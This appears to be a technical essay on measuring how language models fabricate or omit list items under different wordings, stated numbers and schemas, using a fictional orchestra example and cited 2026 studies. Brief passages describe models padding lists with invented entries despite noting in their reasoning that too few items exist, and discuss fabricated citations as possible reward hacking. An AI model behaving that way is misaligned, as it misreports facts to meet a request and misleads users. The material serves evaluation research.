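Their controlled tests produced many false items. In one run, 42% of the words that Qwen2.5-3B listed were not among the 15 it had seen, and so were fabricated. The share was 5% for the 7B model and 1% for the 14B model. In another run, Qwen2.5-7B's lists averaged 5.49 words, the true sets averaged 4.89, and its F1 was 0.417. Very roughly, that implies two correct words, three wrong ones and nearly three omissions per list. Most of the wrong words were probably among the 15 but didn't belong in the list.

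The balance also changed with the task. Qwen2.5-14B did well when asked to list every whole number in a range that met a condition, with a recall of 0.926 and a precision of 0.987. Omissions were the larger problem, though the researchers had discarded any numbers outside 1 to 100 before scoring.

When asked to list every English word with a given meaning, the same model had a recall of 0.448 and a precision of 0.153. For "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies", it left out "pilot" and added "copy", "template" and several other words that the reference dictionary didn't list for that meaning. Some of those additions may be legitimate synonyms, so the true precision is probably higher. Even so, asking for "every" word produced both omissions and wrong additions.

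These tests don't isolate the effect of the word "every", because they included no matching request without it. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of asking for everything. Five general models received data from Formula 1 races and explained decisions such as when a driver stopped for new tyres. The data determined which facts a good explanation should contain. The default prompt didn't specify a length, while a "cover-all" prompt included an instruction to state every fact the data supported.

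| Model | Recall, default prompt | Recall, cover-all prompt | Precision, default prompt | Precision, cover-all prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Asking for everything lowered average recall from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two of the five models gave more complete answers. Most of the fall comes from Grok 4.3. Without it, the average falls only from 0.55 to 0.52. Santillana reports that failed calls to the scoring model sometimes counted as zero coverage until a rescoring, so scoring errors may explain part of Grok's large drop. It is safer to conclude only that the cover-all prompt did not reliably make answers more complete.

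Asking for everything didn't reduce precision either. It rose slightly or stayed the same in every model, which counts against the idea that such a request automatically leads to padding. But the scoring covered only certain types of claim. One model named a driver who did not appear in its data and still received a perfect precision score, so the scoring may have missed other fabricated names. The models were also given the relevant facts, unlike a model that lists from memory.

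Santillana did fine-tune some small models, with encouraging results. After training on complete explanations written from templates, Qwen2.5-3B's recall rose from 0.67 to 0.97 and its precision from 0.83 to nearly 1, while the number of claims per answer fell from 7.0 to 5.6. The model evidently learned what to include and where to stop. However, the test examples had the same form as the training examples, and the cover-all comparison didn't include the fine-tuned models. The orchestra model also lacked this kind of training, because it had no complete lists of violinists to learn from.

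### Requests that assume something exists

Suppose the Lindmoor orchestra has no bassoonist. The request "List all the bassoonists" then contains a false presupposition, because it assumes that the orchestra has at least one. The correct reply is that there are none, and any name listed is a false item. The question "Does the orchestra have any bassoonists?" doesn't make that assumption.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They created 62,411 plausible names for things that don't exist, such as the medical term "levamisole dermatitis", by recombining parts of real names. They discarded any name that occurred in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A second language model then judged whether each answer declined to describe the invented thing, and they counted any answer that didn't decline as a hallucination.

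Six open models with 7 to 12 billion weights hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about whether the thing existed and on 33.4% of questions about what its name meant. Results for individual models, here on a sample of about 1,000 invented terms, were much more varied:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
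| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

Presupposition can't be the whole explanation. Questions about dates and places also assume that the thing exists, yet Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated less on those than when asked directly whether it exists. Jung and Gonen suggest that a date or place question allows only a narrow type of answer, while almost any plausible text can answer a question about meaning. They also found higher rates for other open-ended questions, including one that asked for the three things most similar to the invented term. That question is the closest to a list request, so list requests may also be among the riskier wordings.

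Further training in a specialist field did not consistently help. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B hallucinated in 47.2% of answers, compared with 90.1% for the general Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral 7B did worse than the general Mistral 7B (76.0% against 66.8%), and so did SaulLM 7B on invented legal terms (89.7% against 63.8%). These models had much broader extra training than a narrow question-answer fine-tune provides, but the results still show that a developer can't assume training on a subject teaches a model which things in that subject don't exist.

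A model can also do well on such questions by rejecting every question. Several of the models that hallucinated least, including Llama 3.1 8B, were also among the most likely to decline questions about common, real things. A tester should therefore ask the same questions about an instrument that someone in the orchestra does play. Testers should also check the rest of any answer that contains a correct denial. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 answers that had declined to describe the invented thing, and 17% of them contained a false statement about something else. "There are no bassoonists, but Anselm Roke plays the oboe" would be such an error if Roke does not play the oboe.

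### Routine tasks and casual questions

The context around a request may also affect fabrication. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that had no valid solution or contained another trap, such as the name of a software package that doesn't exist. The models produced code with invented or impossible content in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. They wrongly refused only once in 1,547 answers to matching requests that did have a solution.

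Each request began with one of ten standard phrases. The hallucination rate was highest, at 64%, when the user asked for an example "for our internal docs". It was 56% when the user mentioned an instruction from a technical lead, 52% when they mentioned a deadline, 44% after "Quick question", and 43% when they claimed to be learning the programming language. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models fabricate more when a task sounds like approved, routine work than when it sounds like an open question.

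The documentation phrase and the two question phrases differed by 21 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 34). But each request appeared with only one of the phrases, so the figures come from different requests rather than rewordings of the same one. Adjusting for request category didn't change the order of the phrases, which makes the effect more credible, but with only 21 to 32 requests per phrase, differences within a category could still explain part of it. A tester can avoid this problem by putting the same list request in both contexts.

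Dasu and colleagues' results also suggest that false presuppositions should be plausible. The models accepted the false premise in 94% of the requests that named a nonexistent JavaScript package with an ordinary-looking name, but in only 14% of those with a misspelled real name. An obviously odd request would make a list test too easy. Asking about a missing bassoonist is better than asking about a missing kazoo player, because a chamber orchestra could easily have a bassoonist.

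### Ten wordings for the orchestra model

The table below applies these findings to the orchestra. It leaves out exact counts and minimums such as "at least five", which need separate tests.

| Wording | Compared with "List all the violinists" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| List all the violinists | Reference wording | The four names |
| Who are the violinists? | Paraphrase, close to the training wording | The four names |
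| Give the name of every violinist | Paraphrase, with "every" for "all" | The four names |
| For the concert programme, write the list of violinists | Paraphrase, presented as routine work | The four names |
| Name most of the violinists | Change of meaning | Any three of the four, or all four |
| Name some violinists | Change of meaning | Any two or more of the four |
| Name a few violinists | Change of meaning, no exact number | More than one of the four; score only for false items |
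| Name a violinist | Change of meaning, the training wording | Any one of the four |
| Does the orchestra have any bassoonists? | Different question, no assumption | No |
| List all the bassoonists | Different question, false assumption | A statement that there are none |

The first four wordings have the same correct answer, so the tester can compare false items and omissions across them. If "Who are the violinists?" produces the right four names and "List all the violinists" adds Anselm Roke, the model can retrieve the names but responds wrongly to the second wording. Repeated runs are needed to rule out chance.

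Comparing "all" with "some" helps locate the cause of false items. If the model gives two correct names for "some" and six names for "all", with the false ones at the end, "all" probably makes it continue too long. If it includes the cellist in both lists, it probably mistakes her for a violinist. If it gives the same four names each time, both answers are acceptable, but they don't show that the quantifier affects the model. "Name a violinist" is a useful check in that case, because four names would be too many.

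The answers to the two questions about bassoonists need to be read together. If a model answers "No" to the direct question but then lists two bassoonists, it can give the correct fact when asked but fails when the request assumes the opposite. If it answers "Yes" and lists two bassoonists, rewording the list request is unlikely to be enough, because the model gets the fact wrong even without the false assumption.

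## Testing requests that state a number

When a request states a number that is too high, general chat models tend to lengthen the list to match it. In the most detailed experiment, models listed items from short documents, and the share of lists with too many entries rose from 34.5% when the request gave no number to 55.4% when it stated a minimum. None of the models in these tests had a narrow fine-tune, so the results don't show what happens when a request departs from the training wording.

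### Why an impossible number makes a clear test

If a request is for $k$ items but the true set has only $n$ members, with $k$ larger than $n$, then $k-n$ places on the list have no true item. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) calls these places forced slots. "Name six violinists" has two forced slots, because the Lindmoor orchestra has only four violinists. The model can leave them empty and say there are no more violinists, or it can fill them with repeats or false items. If it gives $k$ different names, at least $k-n$ are false.

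Stating a number also helps to identify the cause of the extra names. In the six-name reply to "List all the violinists", they could have come from a habit of listing about six names or from a mistake about the cellist. With a stated number, the tester can change the expected length and keep everything else the same. If the model gives four names for "Name four violinists", six for "Name six" and eight for "Name eight", the number is almost certainly causing the extra names, because the model has the same information about the orchestra each time.

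### Lists taken from documents

Barali and Paudel tested eight open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), with 0.8 to 32 billion weights, on 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements, medical case reports and passages from novels. Each document contained zero to six items of the kind requested, such as the requests in an email or the medications in a case report. To check the answer lists, each author counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the lists. One author's counts matched the lists for 35 documents, and the other's matched for 38.

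The models had to answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and follow a schema, a description of the answer's required form. A schema can set a minimum or maximum number of list entries. The researchers used 1, 3 and 5 as the number and stated it in several ways. A "shown" minimum appeared only in the prompt, so the model could still write a shorter list. With an "enforced" minimum of $k$, the software also blocked any token that would end the list before it had $k$ entries, which made the probability of stopping early zero.

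The table gives results for documents with fewer than $k$ items, where $k$ was 3 or 5. Repeats and placeholders such as "N/A" did not count as entries.

| How the request stated the number | Lists longer than the true count | True items omitted |
|---|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| "Up to k" in the instruction | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly k" in the instruction | 50.9% | 21.6% |
| Maximum shown in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
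| Minimum shown in the schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| Shown minimum, plus a line saying that fewer is fine | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Enforced minimum | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| Enforced minimum, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% |

Barali and Paudel registered five main comparisons before the full run, so they could not pick the most striking ones afterwards. In the most important comparison, showing a minimum added an average of 0.62 entries (95% interval 0.46 to 0.78) over showing no number, for the same model and document. Raising the minimum from 3 to 5 added another 0.61. A shown minimum produced 1.11 more entries than a shown maximum, and "exactly k" produced 0.10 more than "up to k". With the "N/A" option, there were 0.54 fewer excess entries per forced slot. All five intervals excluded zero.

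The 34.5% in the first row is ordinary error, since these models often list too many items even without a number in the request. To exclude that error, the researchers later looked only at cases where a model's list had the right length when the request stated no number. Showing a minimum made 35.2% of those lists too long, compared with 5.0% for a maximum. This comparison was not in the registered plan, but it gives testers the most useful estimate of the minimum's own effect.

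In a control where the document held at least $k$ true items, showing a minimum did not lengthen lists (the change was −0.15 entries, with an interval from −0.30 to −0.02). This also supports the explanation that a minimum lengthens lists when the document has too few items to meet it, and doesn't make models write more in general.

Even a minimum of one can cause errors. On 105 documents with no true item, models listed something in 34.9% of cases when no number was given, 42.3% when a minimum of one was shown, and 82.4% when that minimum was enforced. In the orchestra example, this would be like asking a model to "Name at least one bassoonist" when the orchestra has none.

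Stating a number in the instruction shortened very long lists and lengthened short ones, so lists were shorter on average but more of them were too long. A tester who looks only at average length could therefore conclude that stating a number reduces padding when it has increased it.

The share of lists that were too long also varied with the exact phrase, from 59.7% with "Extract exactly k requests" to 51.0% with "List k requests" and 44.2% with "Return the top k requests". All three phrases replaced the usual instruction, "List all the requests", so some of the difference from the no-number condition may come from removing "all" rather than adding a number.

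Models also varied widely. With no number, 14.4% of Gemma 4 31B's lists were too long, compared with 16.5% with "up to k", 50.9% with "exactly k" and 62.5% with a shown minimum. Six of the eight models wrote reliably longer lists under a shown minimum. The exceptions were the two smallest, one of which often gave unreadable answers that the scoring program counted as empty lists. Six further open-weight models, tested through commercial services, all wrote longer lists too, and DeepSeek V3.2's grew the most, by 2.39 entries. A tester therefore can't assume that a larger model will be unaffected by a stated number.

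### Most of the padding was real text

In one example, an email contained a single request, about how much time the recipient would spend on certain legal matters. When shown a minimum of three items, Qwen3.5-9B listed that request, a sentence saying that the accounting group knew the answer would be a guess, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". On a receipt with one purchase, the same model added "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL". These extra entries are misplaced rather than fabricated, because they appear in the documents but are not requests or purchases.

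The extra entries were usually real text of the wrong kind. Under a shown minimum, 62.9% were of this type and 29.5% were invented, and most of the rest were pieces of a true item that the model had split in two. Under an enforced minimum, 79.6% were real text of the wrong kind and 9.9% were invented. A program assigned these labels. Barali and Paudel checked a sample by hand and found that 85% of the wrong-kind labels were correct, but only 69% of the "invented" labels were. Correcting for these errors lowers the invented share under a shown minimum to 23.4%, which strengthens the conclusion that most extra entries were not invented.

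A common safeguard is to check that each entry appears in the source. That check removed nearly all the invented entries, but 46.6% of all extra entries produced when the prompt showed a minimum passed it. Checking the orchestra model's answers against a list of players would similarly catch Anselm Roke but miss Greta Vandrey, so the tester needs a list of violinists.

The orchestra model may pad its lists differently because it has no document to copy from. It could fabricate names more often. In one experiment, a model asked for 25 facts from memory invented some once it ran out of true ones. But the orchestra model could also pad its lists with the names of the other players, which are in its fine-tuning data.

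### Attempts to reduce the padding

Barali and Paudel's simplest remedy was to add a line to requests that stated a minimum of k items: "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones." This reduced the share of overlong lists from 55.4% to 31.0%, slightly below the share when the request stated no number. However, the omission rate was 24.3%, compared with 17.0% when no number was stated, so the line also made some models stop too early.

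The line's effect on list length and omissions depended on the model. For Gemma 4 31B, it reduced the share of overlong lists from 62.5% to 16.0%, and omissions were 7.9%, about the same as when the request stated no number. For Olmo 3.1 32B, overlong lists fell from 57.8% to 18.7%, but omissions reached 34.6%, three times their level when the request stated no number. For Qwen3.5-27B and four of the models tested through commercial services, lists were still longer than when the request stated no number. A developer who adds such a line should therefore measure both false items and omissions.

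Allowing "N/A" as an entry gave the models a truthful way to fill a forced slot, and it reduced the share of overlong lists under an enforced minimum from 90.1% to 51.0%. The two smallest models rarely used "N/A", and 83.0% and 89.6% of their lists were still too long. Ministral 3 14B used it readily, and only 24.3% of its lists were too long, but it left out 29.4% of the true items.

Asking again made the problem much worse. Software that checks answers against a schema often returns a short list to the model with an error message. The researchers did this once for each short reply from four models. Among the returned lists with forced slots, 10.0% of Qwen3.5-9B's were too long before the retry and 69.0% were afterwards. Kimi K3's share was 14.0% before the retry and 78.3% after it. An increase is unsurprising because the error message repeated the minimum, but the result shows that an automatic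 retry can turn a correct short list into a wrong one. A user who replies "I asked for six" may have the same effect, though the study didn't test this.

Letting the model reason first did not help either. With reasoning on, the share of Qwen3.5-9B's lists that were too long under a shown minimum rose from 43–47% to 81–83%, while Gemma 4 31B's rose only from 61.8% to 66.1%. In 88–89% of Qwen3.5-9B's overlong lists, the reasoning contained a phrase noting that there were too few items, but the model still padded the list. Searching for phrases is a crude way to analyze reasoning, but testers can still look for such remarks, because they are evidence against the idea that the model thought the extra entries were true.

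### Required fields and stated error counts

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) removed the true items altogether. Thirteen models received social media posts with the numbers of likes and replies but no reply text, and had to describe how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 2% of cases when it could answer in ordinary prose, but in all 40 cases when it had to fill in a JSON form with required fields for the mood, the main themes and a typical reaction. Ten of the thirteen models made up a reaction in every case with the required fields.

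An "insufficient evidence" option stopped GPT-5.5 from making up answers, but the nine open-weight models still did so in 60% to 100% of cases. Without that option, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to complete the form every time, Claude Opus 4.8 usually refused, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up answers in 90% of cases.

These figures describe whole forms, so they overstate the risk for lists. In a second test, Usman gave GPT-5.5 customer support tickets for untranscribed calls. It filled in the customer's mood in 20 of 20 cases, because the form offered only fixed choices. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in that field. The field most like a list request asked for a minimum number of complaints, and GPT-5.5 made up content there in only 3 of 20 cases. A model answering "Name six violinists" in free text can say that there are only four.

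A number can also influence a list when the prompt states it as a fact. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six commercial models 123 passages written by learners of English and asked them to list the grammatical errors. Some prompts stated that the passage contained exactly $N$ errors, where $N$ was the number a human annotator had marked. Others gave a number two higher or two lower.

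The two false numbers differed by four, and the counts reported by the GPT and Claude models differed by 3.28 to 3.74, or 82% to 94% of that gap. The counts from the two Gemini models barely changed, with differences of 0.14 and 0.21. But these models reported too few errors under every prompt, so Yang does not conclude that they are better at resisting a false number.

In a passage with four marked errors, GPT-4o reported one real error when asked whether there were any. When told that there were six, it listed that error and invented five more, including extra spaces that were not in the text. Low numbers shortened the lists. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors in another passage when the request gave no number, but only two when told that there were two.

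Stating a number can shorten a model's list as well as lengthen it. Without a number, GPT-5.4 reported an average of 7.3 more errors than the annotator. When told a number that was two too high, it reported exactly that number every time, so even an inflated number made its lists shorter. Similarly, in Barali and Paudel's experiment, stating a number in the instruction moved list lengths towards $k$ from both above and below.

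### Numbers in requests answered from memory

The orchestra model has to recall its violinists, and an older test in *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match in that respect because it also relies on recall. The test has 1,084 requests such as "List 2 continents that contain the letter 'v'", each asking for more items than exist. The prompt included an instruction to write "no response" if the model could not answer. GPT-4 gave a list in 39% of cases, and on average 65% of the items in those lists were false. Llama-2 13B gave a list in 95% of cases, with 88% of items false on average.

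The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment also included no matching requests with a possible number, so much of the error may come from the difficulty of the conditions rather than the impossible number. GPT-4 had a similar error rate (63%) in a companion task that asked how many items met a condition and then asked for the items, without stating a number. The scoring treated any list as a failure, so it would mark a correct reply to "Name six violinists" as wrong.

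The tester also needs to know how many true items exist. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for 5, 10 or 15 references on computer science topics. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the share of correct titles fell from 55.2% to 34.4% as the number requested rose from 5 to 15. Thousands of real papers exist on such topics, so a truthful list of 15 is possible, and the decline may only reflect the limits of the model's knowledge. With the four violinists, a truthful list of five is impossible however much the model knows.

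### Is padding just obedience?

Barali and Paudel count padding as an error, despite the objection that a model meeting a stated minimum is only following instructions. They agree that this is part of the explanation but give three reasons for their choice. First, the instruction to list the requests is about the document in hand, while a developer writes a schema once, before seeing any document. Second, the short list is the correct answer, and a padded one passes every format check despite being wrong. Third, if meeting the minimum were enough, any filler would be acceptable, including invented entries. Their main measure, the change in list length, is the same whether or not padding counts as an error.

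The first reason does not apply to "Name six violinists", where the number is part of the instruction, but the last reason does. A list padded with the cellist and Anselm Roke still has only four violinists, so it is false and does not satisfy the request.

Obedience to the requested number also can't easily explain the result for "up to k". Four names satisfy "Name up to six violinists", yet this kind of wording raised the share of overlong lists from 34.5% to 42.7%. This evidence is modest, because the "up to" wording also replaced "List all", and a maximum in the schema had almost no effect. The "fewer is fine" result fits the obedience explanation better, because most models padded much less once the prompt permitted a shorter list.

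*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) gives the objection some further support. When a prompt asked for at least two citations, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74% in post-trained models. In three base models, which lack that training, it fell from 9% to below 1%, although a fourth base model, added later, fabricated more. The base models seldom cited anything, so they may have ignored the request. Naboulsi accepts that ordinary instruction-following could explain the results. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of "at least two" from the effect of asking for citations at all.

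A tester can examine this disagreement by comparing two prompts. If "Name six violinists" produces two false names and "Name six violinists, or fewer if there are fewer" produces none, the model probably invented the names to reach six. If the false names remain, the tester should look at what the model has learned about violinists and about when to end a list.

Narrow fine-tuning could make a model pad its list either less or more when a request states a number. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on short answers severely damaged one model's ability to follow explicit instructions. The orchestra model might therefore ignore the "six" and give a single name, as its training examples do. Or it might pad more than its starting model did, if fine-tuning has made the other players' names likely answers to any question about the orchestra.

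### Choosing the numbers

The tester first needs a complete, checked true set, so that $n$ is certain. For the four violinists, these requests cover numbers below, at and above $n$:

| Request | Forced slots | Correct answer | What an error suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name two violinists | 0 | Any two of the four | A false name points to a naming problem, since true names were still available |
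| Name four violinists | 0 | The four names | A false name among four different names means that a violinist is missing |
| Name five violinists | 1 | The four names, and a statement that there are no others | A fifth name shows that even one forced slot can cause padding |
| Name eight violinists | 4 | The same as for five | More false names than for "five" show that the list grows with the number |

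1. Run "List all the violinists" as well, to see how many false items appear without a number. If the model answers "Name four violinists" correctly but adds names to "List all", it can recall the violinists and probably has trouble stopping. A correct answer to "Name four" doesn't show that the model can tell how many there are, because the request gives that away.
2. Use at least two values above $n$. If the model gives six names whether the request says five or eight, the length probably comes from a habit and not from the number.
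3. Repeat the test with groups of other sizes. If the orchestra has two flautists, "Name three" is possible for the violinists and impossible for the flautists, so the same wording serves as its own control.
4. Send every request several times. Even with settings meant to remove randomness, up to 3% of Barali and Paudel's repeated prompts on their own machine changed between an overlong list and an acceptable one.
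5. Give the starting model and the fine-tuned model the same requests with the orchestra's full list of players in the prompt. The starting model has no other information about this orchestra. If both models pad equally, the number in the request is a sufficient explanation. If only the fine-tuned model pads, the fine-tuning has probably changed how it responds to a stated number.

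## Building the test and scoring the lists

To test whether fine-tuning made a model's lists depend on question wording, a tester measures how much the share of false items rises from the training wording to a new wording, and compares that rise with the rise in a second model. The second model is the starting model if it already knew the facts, but must be another fine-tune if the facts were taught only in fine-tuning. Much of the procedure comes from studies of short answers, multiple-choice questions and document extraction. Even with 60 sets, the test reliably detects only large effects, and careless scoring can produce an apparent effect of similar size.

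### Choosing the sets

A usable set is closed, meaning its membership is fixed and someone can list every member. "The Lindmoor orchestra's violinists in the 2026 season" is closed, while "great violinists" is not. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) collected 9,045 list questions, each with three to ten correct items. Many of the questions include dates so that the answers will not change. One asks which branches of a café chain opened from 2000 to 2024, rather than which branches it has.

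The test needs three groups of sets:

| Group | Example | Correct answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the starting model | The Baltic states | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Fine-tuned model against starting model |
| Taught only in the fine-tuning | The Lindmoor violinists | The four names | One fine-tune against another |
| Empty | US states that begin with B; the Lindmoor bassoonists | None | As for the group the facts come from |

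A model may not know the members of a set even if the answer is public. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran took their answers from Wikipedia, yet GPT-5.4, the best of the models they ran without extra reasoning, had an average F1 of only 0.365. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 the relevant Wikipedia page raised its F1 from 0.346 to 0.847, so most of its errors came from recall rather than difficulty writing a list.

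A tester should therefore ask the starting model about each candidate set first and discard the ones it can't list. The tester should not count these answers in the test, because some sets will pass by luck and the model will do worse on them the next time. If the selection round used the training wording and its answers counted, that decline would look like an effect of the new wording.

The sets should also differ in size, because a model that usually lists four names will look accurate if most sets have four members. In most of their nine collections, Barali and Paudel dealt with this by choosing about 15 documents for each true count from zero to three.

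Finally, a second person should check every answer list against its source. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran did this for about 10,000 draft questions, the reviewers approved only 39% without changes. Most problems were typing errors or vague phrasing, but the reviewers also reported missing items 532 times. After the corrections, an audit of 481 questions found errors in 1.7%.

### Writing the paraphrases

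Every version of a test question, whether in the training wording or a paraphrase, must ask for the complete set. "Who plays the violin?" has the same form as the orchestra model's training question, "Who plays the harp?", and asks for all four names, so a tester can compare it with "List all the violinists".

It helps to write several paraphrases for each type of rewording and to report the results for each type separately. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) developed AUGMENT, a method that produces five types of rewording: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, a more formal style, and African American English. They used it to test nine models on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and social bias.

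On the bias questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy averaged over all five types of rewording was only 0.12% lower than with the original text. But it rose by 1.92% with the formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. The average hid both changes because one was an increase and the other a decrease. Falcon-7B-Instruct's accuracy on general knowledge rose by about 2% on average and by 6% with synonyms.

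These effects are small and were found in small models answering multiple-choice questions, but opposite effects can also cancel out in a list test. The orchestra wordings listed earlier already include questions, commands, a synonym for the quantifier and a workplace context. Formal style is a useful addition.

A person should check each paraphrase by hand, because a small change in wording can change the correct answer. The correct answer to "Who can play the violin?", for example, includes a pianist who learned the violin as a child. Language models can write the drafts. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know*, had models reword questions and remove the rewordings that changed the meaning. But automatic checks are more reliable for some kinds of rewording than for others. Chataigner and colleagues compared their filtering program with human judgements of 4,452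 paraphrases. Of the paraphrases the program accepted, people also accepted 93% of those in a formal style, 67% of those that used synonyms and only 43% of those that switched voice.

People also rejected paraphrases that sounded unnatural or changed more than the intended feature, so not all of those failures altered the meaning. Their judgements were uncertain too, and for synonyms the two annotators' agreement was only 0.16 to 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. List requests allow a narrower and more objective check. Two people separately use the orchestra's records to write down the correct answer to each wording, and the tester keeps the wording only if both lists match the true set.

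The tester should keep some paraphrases of every type, and ideally one whole type, out of all training data. A developer who finds that "List every violinist" causes errors may add that wording to the fine-tuning data. The tester can then no longer use that prompt to measure how the model handles new wording, and has to rely on the reserved paraphrases.

### Searching for wordings that cause errors

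A fixed set of paraphrases may miss those that cause the most errors, so some researchers search for them automatically. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to reword factual questions so that other models would answer them wrongly. They used reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, a rewording earned a reward only if a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, found that it kept the meaning, and the reward was larger if it differed from other rewordings of the same question. In the second, the rewording also had to cause a wrong answer to earn a reward.

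The researchers then tested each model on questions it had answered correctly in their original form. The single-rewording error rate is the share of these questions for which one rewording kept the meaning but led to a wrong answer. The worst-case error rate is the share for which at least one of five rewordings did so.

| Model tested | SimpleQuestions, one rewording | SimpleQuestions, worst of five | TruthfulQA, one rewording | TruthfulQA, worst of five |
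|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 73.7% | 45.5% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 14.6% |

For any model, the worst-case rate rises with the number of rewordings, so worst-case rates are comparable only when they use the same number. If each rewording had an independent 36.8% chance of causing an error, at least one of five would cause an error for 90% of questions, compared with the 73.7% in the table. Random variation also produces some of these errors, so a tester should ask each original question five more times and measure how often at least one answer is wrong.

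The judge is another weak point. DeepSeek-V3 classified 87% of the trained model's rewordings of TruthfulQA questions as keeping the meaning, compared with 65% before the training. But the training rewarded the model for rewordings that this same judge accepted, so the model may have learned to produce ones that the judge wrongly accepts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors may affect their results. A person needs to check any wording that the search finds before anyone treats it as evidence.

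Such a search shows whether a harmful wording exists, not how often users will type one, so its results should stay out of the average over ordinary paraphrases. Automated searches can also look for wording cues that the model learned from its training data, which is a separate task.

### Decoding settings and repeated answers

Temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. At zero, it always picks the most likely one. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) selected 1,000 questions per dataset that a model answered correctly at temperature zero, then asked each one ten times at each of several higher temperatures. Accuracy fell in all five models they tested, in some cases by more than 60%. It had little room to rise because they had selected only questions the model answered correctly, but the size of the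 drop is a good reason to use the same temperature for every model and wording.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero merely to reduce noise. Suppose the chance of a correct answer to a true-or-false question is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The average score can therefore become less precise even though repeated answers to the same question agree.

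A better method is to use the temperature that users will get and average several answers. With $n$ questions and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right),$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ is the variation between questions and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average variation between answers to the same question. Repeating reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths, while no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Five answers per wording is a reasonable start for a list test, and after that, adding more sets is usually a better use of effort.

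Each prompt needs to be run more than once, even at temperature zero, especially on hosted services. When Barali and Paudel repeated prompts on an Amazon service, up to 8% of the prompts gave an overlong list on some runs and an acceptable one on others.

The tester should also hold constant the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the maximum answer length, since a list cut off by the software looks like one with omissions. The model has to write its list freely, because Choi's results differed between free generation and forced choice.

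A tester should run the model with reasoning on and with reasoning off if users may have either, because reasoning can hide an effect of fine-tuning. Kaplan (2026) found this, though not with lists, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of which was harmful, and then asked whether it would take more resources or power than a task needed. With reasoning on, its answers were about as good as those of a model fine-tuned only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the share of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower.

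### Matching names and labelling entries

Scoring starts with the text of a reply and ends with a label for every entry.

1. Split the reply into entries, whatever its layout. "Who are the violinists?" may produce a sentence and "List all the violinists" a numbered list. A program that reads only numbered lists would then report a wording effect that doesn't exist, which is the kind of scoring error that Hua and colleagues found in other tasks.
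2. Convert names to a standard form. A table of accepted variants should cover initials, accents, former names and common misspellings, so that "M. Oldenkamp" counts as Marit Oldenkamp.
3. Pair each entry with at most one member of the true set. Otherwise a list containing both "Marit Oldenkamp" and "M. Oldenkamp" would get credit for two violinists.
4. Label each unpaired entry as a repeat, a placeholder such as "N/A", a misplaced item or a fabricated item. This requires the orchestra's full list of players as well as the list of violinists.
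5. Have a person decide the unclear cases without seeing which model or wording produced them.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran automated the pairing by finding the one-to-one match with the greatest word overlap. A judge model then decided whether each pair meant the same thing. The pairing was right 99.7% of the time, and the final scores had a correlation of 0.965 with human scores on 3,313 entries. When a judge model assessed a whole list at once, its verdicts agreed poorly with people's.

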